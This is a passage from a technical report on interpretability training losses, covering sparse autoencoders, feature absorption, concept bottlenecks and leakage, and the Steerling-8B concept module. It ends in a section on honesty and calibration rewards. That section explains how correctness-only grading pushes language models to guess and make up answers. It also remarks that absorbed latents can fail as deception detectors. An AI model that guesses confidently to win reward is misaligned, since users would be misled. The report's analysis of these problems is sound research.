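*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) revives them with an extra term. It typically counts a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without activity. On each example, the live latents leave an error e = x − x̂, and the 512 dead latents closest to being active try to predict it:

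L_aux = |e − ê|²

Here ê is the dead latents' prediction. A dead latent now gets a gradient if its direction covers something the live latents miss, so it can come back into use. The term usually has a weight of 1/32 and adds about 10% to the compute. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) still uses it for transcoders, a related tool that predicts a layer's output instead of reconstructing its activations.

The revival term doesn't always work. In tests on artificial data, *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found more dead latents when the autoencoder could use only about 15 latents per example, even with the revival term. The dead latents still fired occasionally, but too rarely to count as live. The paper suggests that training had settled into a poor solution.

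Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, needed a different revival term because their tool has a different objective. An encoder compresses each token's activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to 16 active concepts out of 32,768. A decoder, which is a copy of the same model with a small trainable addition, uses those concepts to predict the next part of the text. Reviving concepts through a prediction of the leftover error would have required twice as many passes through the decoder. The team instead used

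L_aux = −(ε/k) Σ wᵢ · a

where a is the activation vector, wᵢ is the encoder's direction for concept i, and the sum covers the k = 500 inactive concepts that best match a. Each step moves these directions a little towards a. The term has no minimum, since a longer wᵢ can always lower it further, but a concept drops out of the sum once it becomes active.

Nearly a third of the concepts died during training on 72 million tokens without this term, while more than 90% stayed active with it. Giving every direction the same length did not help, nor did starting with many active concepts and then reducing the number.

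The revival term also improved the concepts by two measures. The first was how accurately a model could predict where a concept would be active, using a description of the concept written by a separate language model. The second was how well the best single concept identified a fact about a user, such as marital status. Between 36 and 72 million tokens, both scores kept rising with the term, while without it the first stopped improving and the second got worse. Part of the gain in the first score may come from having fewer dead concepts in the average, because many dead concepts score badly.

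### Feature absorption

A live latent with a clear description can still fail to activate where it should. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, traced this failure to the sparsity term. The failure occurs when one concept always implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S".

Suppose "starts with S" is present in 25% of inputs and "short" in 5%, and each concept adds a vector of length 1. An autoencoder could give each concept its own latent. It could also include the "starts with S" vector in the latent for "short" and turn the "starts with S" latent off for that word.

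| | Separate latents | "Starts with S" absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents on "short" | 2 | 1 |
| Average number of active latents | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Average L1 penalty | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

Both solutions reconstruct the input perfectly, but absorption has the lower sparsity penalty, so training favours it. Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder on artificial data with these frequencies and got the absorbed solution. When the concepts occurred independently, the same method recovered them correctly.

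Researchers found a real case in an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B. One latent was active on most words that start with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. The "short" latent's direction had only about a fifth as much of "starts with S" in it as the general latent's direction, but the "short" latent was about five times as strong on that word, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching it off greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. This effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part of the latent's direction.

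Absorption occurred in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds of already published ones, and was more common in wider and sparser autoencoders. The measure probably undercounts absorption, because it includes only cases where the general latent is completely silent and a single other latent dominates. Someone who looks only at the examples where a latent is most active would miss the cases where it should be active but is silent. A latent is therefore risky to use as a detector for deception, since it could be silent on the specific kinds of deception that have their own latents.

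### The wrong sparsity level

Absorption leaves the reconstruction perfect. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes a worse problem, in which a wrong dictionary gets a better reconstruction score than the correct one. This happens when the developer allows fewer active latents than there are concepts present.

Their smallest example has two concepts, A and B, whose directions are at right angles and have length 1. A occurs alone in 40% of inputs, A and B occur together in 40%, and neither occurs in 20%. Only one latent may be active at a time. The correct dictionary has one latent for A and one for B. The mixed dictionary replaces the latent for A with a blend of 0.6 A and 0.4 B, scaled to length 1.

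| Input | Share of inputs | Error, correct dictionary | Error, mixed dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 40% | 0 | 0.31 |
| A and B | 40% | 1 | 0.08 |
| Neither | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.40 | 0.15 |

When both concepts occur but only one latent can be active, the correct dictionary loses B completely, while the blend captures most of both. If two latents could be active, the correct dictionary would have no error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that, for any number of concepts, small changes away from the correct dictionary lower the average error whenever some inputs contain more concepts than the limit on active latents allows.

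They also trained autoencoders on artificial data with 50 concepts, of which 11 were present on average. With only 5 latents active, the trained autoencoder had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one they built from the true concepts, but every latent in the trained one was partly wrong. When two concepts rarely occur together, the mixing is negative, so a latent for French poetry might contain a little of "not Harry Potter". Too many active latents also caused mixing, but many latents were still correct. Starting with too many and reducing the number during training worked well, while starting with too few did lasting damage.

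These results make the frontier a less reliable way to compare designs. At low L0, an autoencoder may reconstruct better because it mixes concepts more effectively.

Nobody knows the true number of concepts in a real model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose using the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of lat directions as a proxy. Mixing makes these directions more alike, which raises the average. On artificial data, the average is lowest at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rises sharply below about 200 active latents. Small groups of latents also best predict labelled properties of the text at roughly this point, which supports the estimate. Most published autoencoders they checked have an L0 below 100.

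The proxy is better at ruling out values that are far too low than at finding the best one, because the average barely changes over a wide range of higher values. The best value may also differ between latents. If it is about 200, a faithful description of one token is much longer than most people would want to read.

### Five terms for taking weights apart

Autoencoders describe activations, which are the results of a model's computation. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, tried to describe the weights that do the computing. The team, half of whom work at the interpretability company Goodfire, split each weight matrix into simple pieces:

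W = Δ + Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Each piece is the product of a column u_c and a row v_cᵀ, which is the simplest kind of matrix, and Δ is whatever the pieces leave out. A separate network gives each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 for every token. A piece with g = 0 should be removable on that token without changing the output. To test this, the training program multiplies each piece by a mask,

m = g + (1 − g)r

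where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A piece with g = 1 always stays fully on, while one with g = 0 can be on, off or anywhere between. Training minimises five terms.

| Term | What it penalises | What it prevents | Weight of the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference | The average squared entry of Δ | Computation hidden outside the pieces | 10,000,000 |
| Random masking | Changes in the output when r is random | Pieces that work only in one exact combination | 0.5 |
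| Adversarial masking | Changes in the output when an optimiser picks r to do the most damage | Harmful combinations that random masks miss | 0.5 |
| Importance | The total importance per token | Every piece counting as necessary | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | Importance, with an extra charge for pieces in frequent use | One piece doing several unrelated jobs | 0.0001 |

KL divergence measures the changes in the output. Without the masking terms, the decomposition could contain one piece for each training example, which reproduces the model's output on that example alone. With all the other pieces off, the decomposition would be perfectly sparse and accurate, but it would be a lookup table unrelated to how the model works. Random masking switches some of the other pieces partly on, which ruins the table's output.

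Random masks seldom include the worst combinations, though. When the team trained without the adversarial term, an optimiser could find masks that made the output worse than random guessing. A commenter had suggested a similar test for Drori's pruned circuits.

The importance term sums gᵖ over all the pieces, where g is a piece's importance. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which makes the sum more like a count of the pieces with nonzero importance. An importance of 0.01 adds only 0.0001 to the sum at p = 2 but 0.16 at p = 0.4.

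This term doesn't favor splitting a piece that does two unrelated jobs, because one piece that is necessary on 400 tokens adds the same penalty as two that are each necessary on 200. The frequency term favors splitting by multiplying each piece's total by the base-2 logarithm of 1 plus that total. In a single batch, the penalty is then 400 × log₂ 401, or about 3,460, for the one piece and 400 × log₂ 201, or about 3,060, for the two pieces together.

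### Why the weights of the terms differ so much

The largest loss weight in the table is 100 billion times the smallest, mainly because the terms use different units. The weight-difference term averages squared differences over about 28 million model weights, and it ended training at 0.0000024. Multiplying this average by 10 million is the same as multiplying the sum of the squared differences by about 0.35. The importance and frequency terms add up values over thousands of pieces for each token. The importance term plus half the frequency term ended at 1,102, while the random masking term ended at 0.24 and the adversarial masking term at 0.57.

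After weighting, these values become 24 for the weight difference, 0.22 for importance and frequency together, 0.12 for random masking and 0.29 for adversarial masking. The weight difference therefore makes up about 97% of the total loss, yet its weight needs little tuning. Bushnaq and colleagues advise raising it tenfold at a time until the pieces add up to the original model, and say it is safe to overshoot considerably. The weight of the importance term, 0.0002, is one of the most sensitive settings. Setting it too high makes the decomposition collapse and reproduce the model badly, while setting it too low leaves too many pieces active.

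### What the decomposition achieved

The team applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces were used, and an average of 205 were needed per token. The table shows how well the pieces reproduced the model. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

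| Version | Next-token loss | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces on, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded pieces randomly masked | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

Keeping only the necessary pieces raises the loss by 0.23. That increase undoes most of what the model learned in the last 88% of its training, so the short description leaves out a lot.

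The pieces still compare well with transcoders. At equal sparsity, replacing the model's feed-forward layers with transcoders trained in the standard way raised the loss more than using the pieces did. Some transcoders trained directly on the model's output did better than the pieces, but only under the conditions they were trained for. When transcoders trained on the original model's activations received activations already altered by other transcoders, or the reverse, the rise in loss was 3 to 20 times as large. The pieces gave similar results in both conditions. A language model rated the pieces about as coherent as the latents of standard transcoders, once the team ignored importances below 0.1.

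The number of pieces active at least once in a million tokens also stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the team varied the number available by a factor of eight. Transcoders used nearly all the latents they had, often by splitting one concept into several narrower ones. This contrast is good evidence that the masking terms prevent needless splitting. The team could also follow computations spread over several attention heads, and changed the model's predictions of emoticons by editing a single piece.

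The main weakness is poor resistance to adversarial masks. Harmful masks found in 20 optimisation steps produced a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original output, but those found in 320 steps produced 40.2. Some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces therefore matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete resistance would be too strict, because an adversary can combine tiny, normally harmless effects from many idle parts of the model. They suggest requiring resistance only to changes that someone might realistically make when studying or editing the model, but they do not know how much resistance is enough.

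## Losses that tie a model's internals to human concepts

A sparse description of a model can still consist of parts that nobody can name. Developers can avoid this by choosing the concepts first, labelling the training data with them, and adding a loss term that trains particular activations to match the labels. This term directly rewards matching human concepts, but an activation that matches its label well can still carry other information.

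### Concept bottlenecks

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied models made of two networks. A concept network g takes an input, such as a knee x-ray, and predicts concepts such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint. An answer network f then predicts the severity of arthritis from those concept predictions alone. Joint training minimises

L = L_task(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_concept(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

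where y is the right answer and cⱼ is the label for concept j. As λ approaches zero, this becomes ordinary training. A very large λ amounts to sequential training, in which g learns the concepts first and f then learns from g's predictions. In independent training, f learns from the true labels and receives g's predictions only when the model is in use.

A user can correct the concepts such a model predicts. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, they can change that prediction, and f recomputes the grade. When the researchers simulated this by replacing two of the ten predicted concepts with their true values, the typical error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a severity scale from 0 to 3.

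They also trained models to identify 200 bird species through 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The table gives the errors without any corrections.

| Model | Error in x-ray grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| No concept loss | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Concept loss, no bottleneck | 0.425 | 16.2% |

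The bottleneck improved results on x-rays, where radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade, but worsened them on birds. The ordinary auxiliary term in the last row improved both tasks, so the drop on birds came from forcing every answer through the concepts, not from the extra loss. But without the bottleneck a user can't correct the model, because changing a predicted concept has no effect on the answer.

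The term's weight, λ, also matters. On the x-rays, with λ = 0.01 instead of 1, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. The answer network had learned to use the concept predictions for something other than what their labels described.

### Concept leakage

Researchers call it leakage when a concept score carries information beyond its label. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu (2021) questioned joint training in particular, because it rewards any score that helps with the task.

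Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage also occurs without joint training. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and trained a concept network to give the probabilities "is a 4" and "is a 5". A separate network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two probabilities. The true labels are always "no", so they can't distinguish odd from even. Accuracy should therefore have been 50%, but it was 69%. An image that looks a little more like a 4 gets a slightly higher probability of being one, so even very low probabilities contain information about the digit's shape.

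Missing concepts make leakage worse. In another test, the answer depended on three independent concepts, but the bottleneck had room for only two. A network given the true labels of those two reached an AUC of 0.875, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999, so its two concept scores must also have carried information about the third concept. Adding a spare, unlabelled slot did not solve the problem, because the slot did not reliably represent the missing concept.

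Removing correlations between the scores did not stop the leakage either. A score that is equally often −1, 0 and 1 has no correlation with its own square, yet determines it completely. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, a 2022 paper, attributes the leakage to soft scores, which can take any value between 0 and 1. Rounding them leaves less room for extra information. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could capture a surprising amount about the digit images.

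Accuracy is a poor guide to leakage, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out. A direct measure, from *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), compares each predicted concept ĉ with its true value c. The benchmark *CBM-Bench* (2026) writes it as

leakage = max(0, I(ĉ; y)/H(y) − I(c; y)/H(y))

H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer, and I is how much knowing the concept reduces that uncertainty. If yes and no are equally likely answers, H(y) is one bit. In that case, if the score provides 0.1 bits about the answer and the true label provides none, the leakage is 0.1.

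This leakage score can also mislead. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), an ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.0523 and a variant called ECBM scored 0.0017. ECBM scored lower because it predicts the answer from the image, not from its concepts. A low score is a good sign only if the model uses its concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts any path around the bottleneck as a direct route for leakage.

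### Penalties on input gradients

An earlier method needs no concept layer. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, asked people to mark the parts of each input that should not affect the answer. Their penalty acts on the slope of the model's output with respect to those parts:

λ Σ_d (A_d × slope of Σₖ log pₖ at x_d)²

Here A_d is 1 if input x_d is irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and pₖ is the probability of answer k. For example, the slope of a linear score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with respect to x₂ is w₂, so penalising the square of that slope is weight decay on w₂ alone.

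The researchers tested the penalty on digit images with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square matched the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without the penalty, the network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. Penalising the slopes at the squares raised its test accuracy to about 96%, the level it reached on ordinary digits.

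Choosing λ by held-out accuracy fails here because held-out data from the same source contains the same false clue. Ross and colleagues instead raised λ until the penalty and the task loss were of similar size, which usually meant λ = 1,000. Changing λ by a factor of ten made little difference.

The method requires someone to know which inputs are irrelevant. It also works poorly when single inputs mean little to people, as with pixels or the numbers that represent a word. A language model's reason for an answer usually involves a topic or an intention spread over many tokens, which is easier to describe as a concept than as a set of individual inputs.

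### How Steerling-8B splits its hidden state

Concept bottlenecks began in classification, where a short list of concepts may be enough. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a strict bottleneck can discard information the task needs. Another survey, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (January 2026), reports that models built to be interpretable typically do worse than opaque ones on large, complex tasks.

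In August 2026 the company Guide Labs described Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters that was meant to overcome this (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*). It is a diffusion language model, trained to predict tokens that have been hidden in a text. An automated system first drew up a list of 33,732 concepts and labelled about 1.5 trillion tokens of text with them, one short chunk at a time.

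For a sample of 34 concepts, people rated how well names fitted the words that were unusually common in text about each concept. The system's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. These ratings support the system's names but don't test whether it attached them to the right chunks.

Just before the output layer, a concept module splits the model's activation vector h into three parts:

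h = k̂ + û + ε

k̂ = Σ kᵢKᵢ and û = Σ uⱼUⱼ

The known part k̂ is a sum over the 33,732 labelled concepts. Each has an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1 and a learned vector Kᵢ. The unknown part û has the same form, but its 101,196 concepts have no labels, and training determines what they represent. The residual ε is whatever remains.

The output layer is linear, so each token's score is the sum of contributions from the three parts. Suppose h = (3, 1), k̂ = (2, 0), û = (0.5, 0.8) and ε = (0.5, 0.2), and a token's score is the sum of the two numbers in h. The score is 4, of which 2 comes from known concepts, 1.3 from unknown concepts and 0.7 from the residual. A user can further divide the 2 among individual named concepts.

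This arithmetic is exact for any k̂ and û, because the residual makes up the difference, so the split alone doesn't make the model use its concepts. The residual can also carry leaked information around the bottleneck. To discourage its use, the training program randomly drops the residual at a rate of 10% in pretraining.

Madsen and colleagues report a "concept contribution", the share of the score that does not come from the residual. In the example it is 3.3/4, or 82.5%, although named concepts supply only half the score. A model could have a high concept contribution while relying mostly on unlabelled concepts.

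### The four losses

Training minimises

L = L_LM + λ_c L_concept + λ_r L_rec + λ_i L_indep

with all three weights set to 1. The language-modelling loss L_LM is the cross-entropy on the hidden tokens, computed after the concept module.

The concept loss has to deal with labels that say a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk but not where. It combines the activations at the chunk's hidden tokens into one probability:

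P(concept in chunk) = 1 − Πₜ (1 − kₜ)

With activations of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 at three tokens, this is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.6. If the concept is labelled present, the loss is −log 0.6, or 0.51. If it is labelled absent, the loss is −log 0.4, or 0.92. The program averages the loss over all the concepts.

Steerling's concept loss is low, at 0.002, but it is hard to interpret because nearly all concepts are absent from any one chunk. If each chunk contained 10 of the 33,732 concepts, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 10 in 33,732 would have a loss of about 0.0027.

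The reconstruction loss trains the unknown part to represent whatever the labelled concepts leave out:

L_rec = average of |û − (h − k\*)|²

where k\* is the known part computed from the true labels instead of the model's predictions. If û matches its target exactly, the residual contains only the difference between k\* and k̂.

The independence loss discourages the unknown part from repeating what the known part already represents. Let Φ and Ψ be tables of k̂ and û for the n hidden tokens in a batch, with one row for each token and the average of each column subtracted. Then

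L_indep = ‖ΨᵀΦ‖² / (d²(n − 1))

where d is the length of h and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries. Each entry of ΨᵀΦ measures how one coordinate of û varies with one coordinate of k̂ across tokens. The loss is zero when no coordinate of one part has a linear relationship with any coordinate of the other.

Stop-gradients ensure that the reconstruction and independence losses update only the small network that produces û, and the independence loss treats k̂ as fixed. Otherwise, the rest of the model could lower the reconstruction loss just by shrinking h. The restriction also prevents these two terms from making h easier to explain.

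The independence loss detects only linear relationships. Madsen and colleagues argue that this is the right standard because the output layer is linear. This standard is reasonable for adding up contributions to a score, but it doesn't rule out the problem that Mahinpei and colleagues found, in which uncorrelated parts still carry the same information.

### How shrinking the unknown part lowers the independence loss

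The independence loss also depends on the size of the vectors. If the model multiplies û by a number c, every entry of Ψ changes by the same factor, so

‖(cΨ)ᵀΦ‖² = c² ‖ΨᵀΦ‖²

Halving û cuts the loss to a quarter but leaves the correlation between the two parts unchanged, because correlation does not depend on scale. If this were the only term, the model could reduce it to zero by setting û to zero.

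The reconstruction loss opposes this. Suppose û starts out equal to its target, whose average squared length is R, and the independence loss is then I. After scaling by c, the two losses add up to

(1 − c)²R + c²I

The minimum is at c = R/(R + I). If I is a quarter of R, then c = 0.8. This is the one-weight example from the start of the report, with I/R in place of λ. The reconstruction loss prevents û from collapsing to zero, but shrinking it somewhat still lowers the total loss. The model can also lower the independence loss as intended, by removing from û whatever overlaps with the known concepts. We can't tell from the value of the loss which of these happened.

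The loss can also change when the relationship between the parts stays the same. Hiding twice as many tokens roughly doubles it, and doubling the model's width while keeping the vectors the same length cuts it to a quarter. A lower loss in a larger model is therefore weak evidence that the parts are better separated. Dividing the loss by the average squared lengths of the centred k̂ and û would cancel the c² and give a better measure.

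### Teacher forcing and the residual

Neither of these terms prevents leakage into the known concepts. The language-modelling loss rewards any activation kᵢ that helps to predict tokens, so the activation for "sports" might also carry information about gender. Steerling's main protection is teacher forcing. With probability α, training replaces the predicted known part with k\*, which contains only the labels and so cannot leak anything else.

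In pretraining, α for the known part starts at 1, begins to fall after 15% of the run, and settles at 0.5 halfway through. The unknown part has no labels, so the program substitutes h − k\* for it, with a probability that falls from 1 to 0.5 by the end of the run. Full teacher forcing throughout would leave the model unprepared to work without labels, which aren't available when it is used.

The team tested these choices on models with about 1.5 billion parameters. Letting α for the known part fall to zero had no effect on capability but made the concepts much less meaningful. A language model rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how well the tokens that each concept promotes matched its name. The average was about 3.7 when α had a floor of 0.5 and about 2.6 when the floor was zero. This suggests that teacher forcing protects the meaning of the concepts with little loss of capability. However,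 with α at 0.5 the model still trains on its own predictions half the time, and none of the team's four interpretability metrics measures leakage into individual concepts.

Removing the residual reduced capability. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning where guessing scores 25%, accuracy fell from about 36% to 31%. The concept contribution rose to 100%, but only because the model had no other path. The team kept the residual, so Steerling's capability depends partly on a channel that its concepts don't explain.

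### What the concept module costs

Madsen and colleagues conclude that interpretability imposes a "small, fixed" offset rather than a penalty that grows with scale. Their best evidence comes from training next-token and diffusion language models with and without the concept module. They trained models of several sizes at each of four compute budgets and estimated the lowest loss achievable at each budget. They counted the module's own computation, which makes the comparison at equal compute fair. Their totals leave out the compute needed to label the text. Running the 600-million-parameter labelling model over 1.5 trillion tokens would add roughly 2% to Steerling's training compute.

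The compute budgets listed in the paper run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50 rather than the three orders of magnitude it describes. The budgets for models with and without the module overlap only between about 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations, a factor of ten. The paper calls the gap in loss at equal compute small, but it plots the losses without stating the gap as a number, so readers can't check its size.

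It reports how quickly the lowest loss falls as compute C grows by fitting a power law, with loss proportional to C raised to an exponent. A separate fit estimates the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. Brackets show 90% intervals.

| Model family | Exponent | Loss with unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Next-token with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
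| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

The offset that the team calls fixed is a difference between exponents, so the difference between the losses keeps changing. With ten times the compute, the loss of the next-token models falls by 12.9% without the module and 14.9% with it. For the diffusion models, the figures are 11.5% and 15.3%. If these trends continued, the models with the module would eventually reach a lower loss than those without it. The estimated losses at unlimited compute also imply this, since they are about 0.7 lower with the module for both types of model, but their intervals are far too wide to support it.

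The team offers a more plausible explanation. The list of concepts has the same length at every model size, so the module takes up far more of a small model. It makes up about 89% of the parameters when the rest of the model has 10 million, but only about 4% in Steerling. This large share makes small models with concepts do unusually badly, which exaggerates the later improvement. Because of this bias, these experiments can't show whether the remaining gap would stay constant, disappear or grow once the module is a negligible part of the model.

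The module may also change how best to divide compute between model size and training text. For next-token models, the exponent relating the best model size to compute rose from 0.528 to 0.621, and the 90% intervals don't overlap. The team calls this shift small. With ten times the compute, the best model would be 4.2 times as large instead of 3.4 times. The interpretability metrics generally improve with compute, though some benefit more from larger models and others from more text.

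Steerling used about 250 times as much compute as the largest budget in these experiments. The fit that allows for a remaining loss predicted a loss of 2.61 for it, and the actual loss was 2.72. This is fairly accurate for such a large extrapolation, but it concerns only models with the concept module. Guide Labs did not train an 8-billion-parameter model without the module on the same data, so nobody knows what Steerling's loss would have been without it.

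The comparison with other developers' models can't fill this gap. The table gives the models' percentage scores before instruction tuning. The average covers seven benchmarks, and the table shows three of them: HellaSwag, MMLU (a broad test of knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

| Model | Average | HellaSwag | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 70.3 | 46.4 | 44.4 |
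| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 76.0 | 45.9 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 75.4 | 48.2 | 17.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 79.1 | 65.4 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 81.2 | 64.3 | 46.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 70.5 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 83.8 | 63.7 | 67.5 |

The six other models average 57.8, and Steerling scores 6.2 points, or about 11%, lower. The other models used 2 to 16 times as much compute, which could explain some or all of the difference. LLaDA is the closest match in design because it is also a diffusion model. It scores almost the same as Steerling on HellaSwag and far higher on knowledge and mathematics.

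Some of Steerling's weaknesses are unrelated to concepts. The team traced its poor performance in mathematics and code partly to a shortage of such text in pretraining, and a drop in its MMLU score to hiding too many tokens late in the run. The results show that a model with a concept module can be useful, but they don't measure how much the module reduces capability. The reduction could be close to zero or several points.

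### The late rise in the independence loss

Steerling's independence loss stayed low for about two-thirds of pretraining, then rose sharply to a peak of about 2.7 and ended at 1.907. The team had not seen this rise in its smaller test runs. Researchers also could not reliably steer a late checkpoint's output through the concepts.

The team blames two schedules that reached their difficult stages at the same time. The typical share of hidden tokens rose from 20% to 80% over the run, which left the model with little context. Teacher forcing had also declined, so the model relied more on its own predicted concepts, and the known and unknown parts began to carry overlapping information. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on timing, because the team did not repeat the run with one schedule altered. Longer vectors would also have raised the loss, even if the correlation between the parts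 had not changed.

The team tried to repair the problem in mid-training, a further 150 billion tokens of training with new data and settings. From then on û would always be the model's own prediction, and the original penalty would put no pressure on the residual. The team therefore replaced it with two terms, each with half the original weight:

½ L_indep(û, k̂) + ½ L_indep(ε, k̂)

The extra term matters because the three parts must add up to h, so anything that û loses by shrinking moves into the residual, which the original penalty didn't cover. Suppose the residual starts at zero and the original loss is I, so that the two-term penalty is I/2. Moving all of û into the residual leaves the penalty at I/2, but moving half of it makes each term I/8, for a total of I/4. The extra term therefore removes most of the incentive to move information into the residual, but splitting the same information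 between û and the residual still lowers the penalty.

After mid-training, the independence loss was 1.546, a fall of 19%. The concept contribution rose slightly, from 0.851 to 0.876. Madsen and colleagues credit the two-term penalty with the lower independence loss, but they changed many other things in the same run:

- They hid tokens at a uniform range of rates instead of mostly high ones.
- They reduced teacher forcing to zero.
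- They raised the dropout rate of the residual from 10% to 30%.
- They limited each prediction to 32 known and 128 unknown concepts.
- They lowered the learning rate to zero over the run.
- They used more mathematics and code, and added four short phases of training for steering.

No experiment isolates the effect of the new penalty, and the team's scaling experiments give good reason to suspect that the other changes lowered Steerling's independence loss. The smaller models in those experiments also finished with a phase that reduced teacher forcing of the known concepts, limited the number of active concepts and lowered the learning rate. Their independence loss fell by a factor of 3 to 10, from between 30 and 80 to between 5 and 20. Their losses started much higher than Steerling's, so the same changes may have had a smaller effect on Steerling, but they could easily account for its 19%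 fall.

Shrinkage could also explain it. The loss depends on c², so making û 10% smaller would lower the loss by 19% without changing the correlation. Limiting the number of active unknown concepts might have shrunk û, because û would then be a sum of far fewer vectors. A run with the old penalty and all the other changes would show what the new penalty contributed, especially if the team also reported correlations.

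The improvement was lost when Guide Labs next trained the model to follow instructions. The independence loss rose to 2.863, well above its value before the repair, although the two-term penalty was still in use. The team suggests that concepts appear differently in an assistant's answers than in ordinary text, but has not tested this. Over the same period, the concept contribution rose to 0.893 and the rating of the concepts' tokens rose from 3.77 to 3.81, so anyone who followed only those two metrics would have missed the rise in the independence loss.

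## Honesty terms on answers and stated confidence

The simplest honesty terms score a model's answers and the confidence it states in them, rather than its activations. Concept losses, by contrast, train activations to match human labels but don't reward the model for telling the truth. Most of these honesty terms are added to the reward in reinforcement learning.

### Correctness, calibration and honesty

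An answer is correct if it matches the facts. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right; for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. A model is honest if it does not contradict what it represents as true. Any one of these properties can fail while the other two hold.

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot how long a laptop's battery lasts, and the right answer is 10 hours.

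| What fails | What the model represents as true | What it states | Share of its answers at that confidence that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Probably 8 hours | 8 hours, 60% sure | 60% |
| Calibration | Almost certainly 10 hours | 10 hours, 99% sure | 70% |
| Honesty | 8 hours | 10 hours, 90% sure | 90% |

In the last row, the chatbot repeats the manufacturer's script. The script is right about this laptop, and its confidence is justified on average, but the chatbot contradicts what it represents as true.

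Calibration is a property of many answers together. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bands by stated confidence. It takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers in each band, then averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each band. If a model always states 99% and is right 70% of the time, its error is 0.29.

A model can bring this error to zero by stating its average accuracy every time, but that doesn't help users decide which answers to trust. Researchers therefore also report the AUC, the probability that a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one. A model that always states the same confidence has an AUC of 0.5.

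### Why rewarding only correct answers encourages guessing

Suppose a grader gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so even an unlikely guess scores better on average than admitting ignorance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students facing hard exam questions, and argues that training and most evaluations reward guessing in this way. It recommends that developers change the scoring of the main benchmarks instead of adding new tests for made-up answers.

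Deducting points for wrong answers would discourage guessing when the model is unsure. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses c points, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − c(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is above c/(1 + c). Guessing is then worthwhile above 50% with a deduction of 1, and above 75% with a deduction of 3. But this sets the same threshold for everyone, and a doctor needs a higher one than someone doing a pub quiz. If the model states a calibrated confidence with each answer, users can choose their own threshold.

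### Scoring rules that favour the true probability

To train a model to state calibrated confidence, the developer needs a penalty that is lowest, on average, when the stated confidence equals the true probability of being right. Statisticians call such a penalty a proper scoring rule. The best-known example is the Brier score,

(q − a)²

where q is the stated confidence and a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer is right with probability p, the average penalty is

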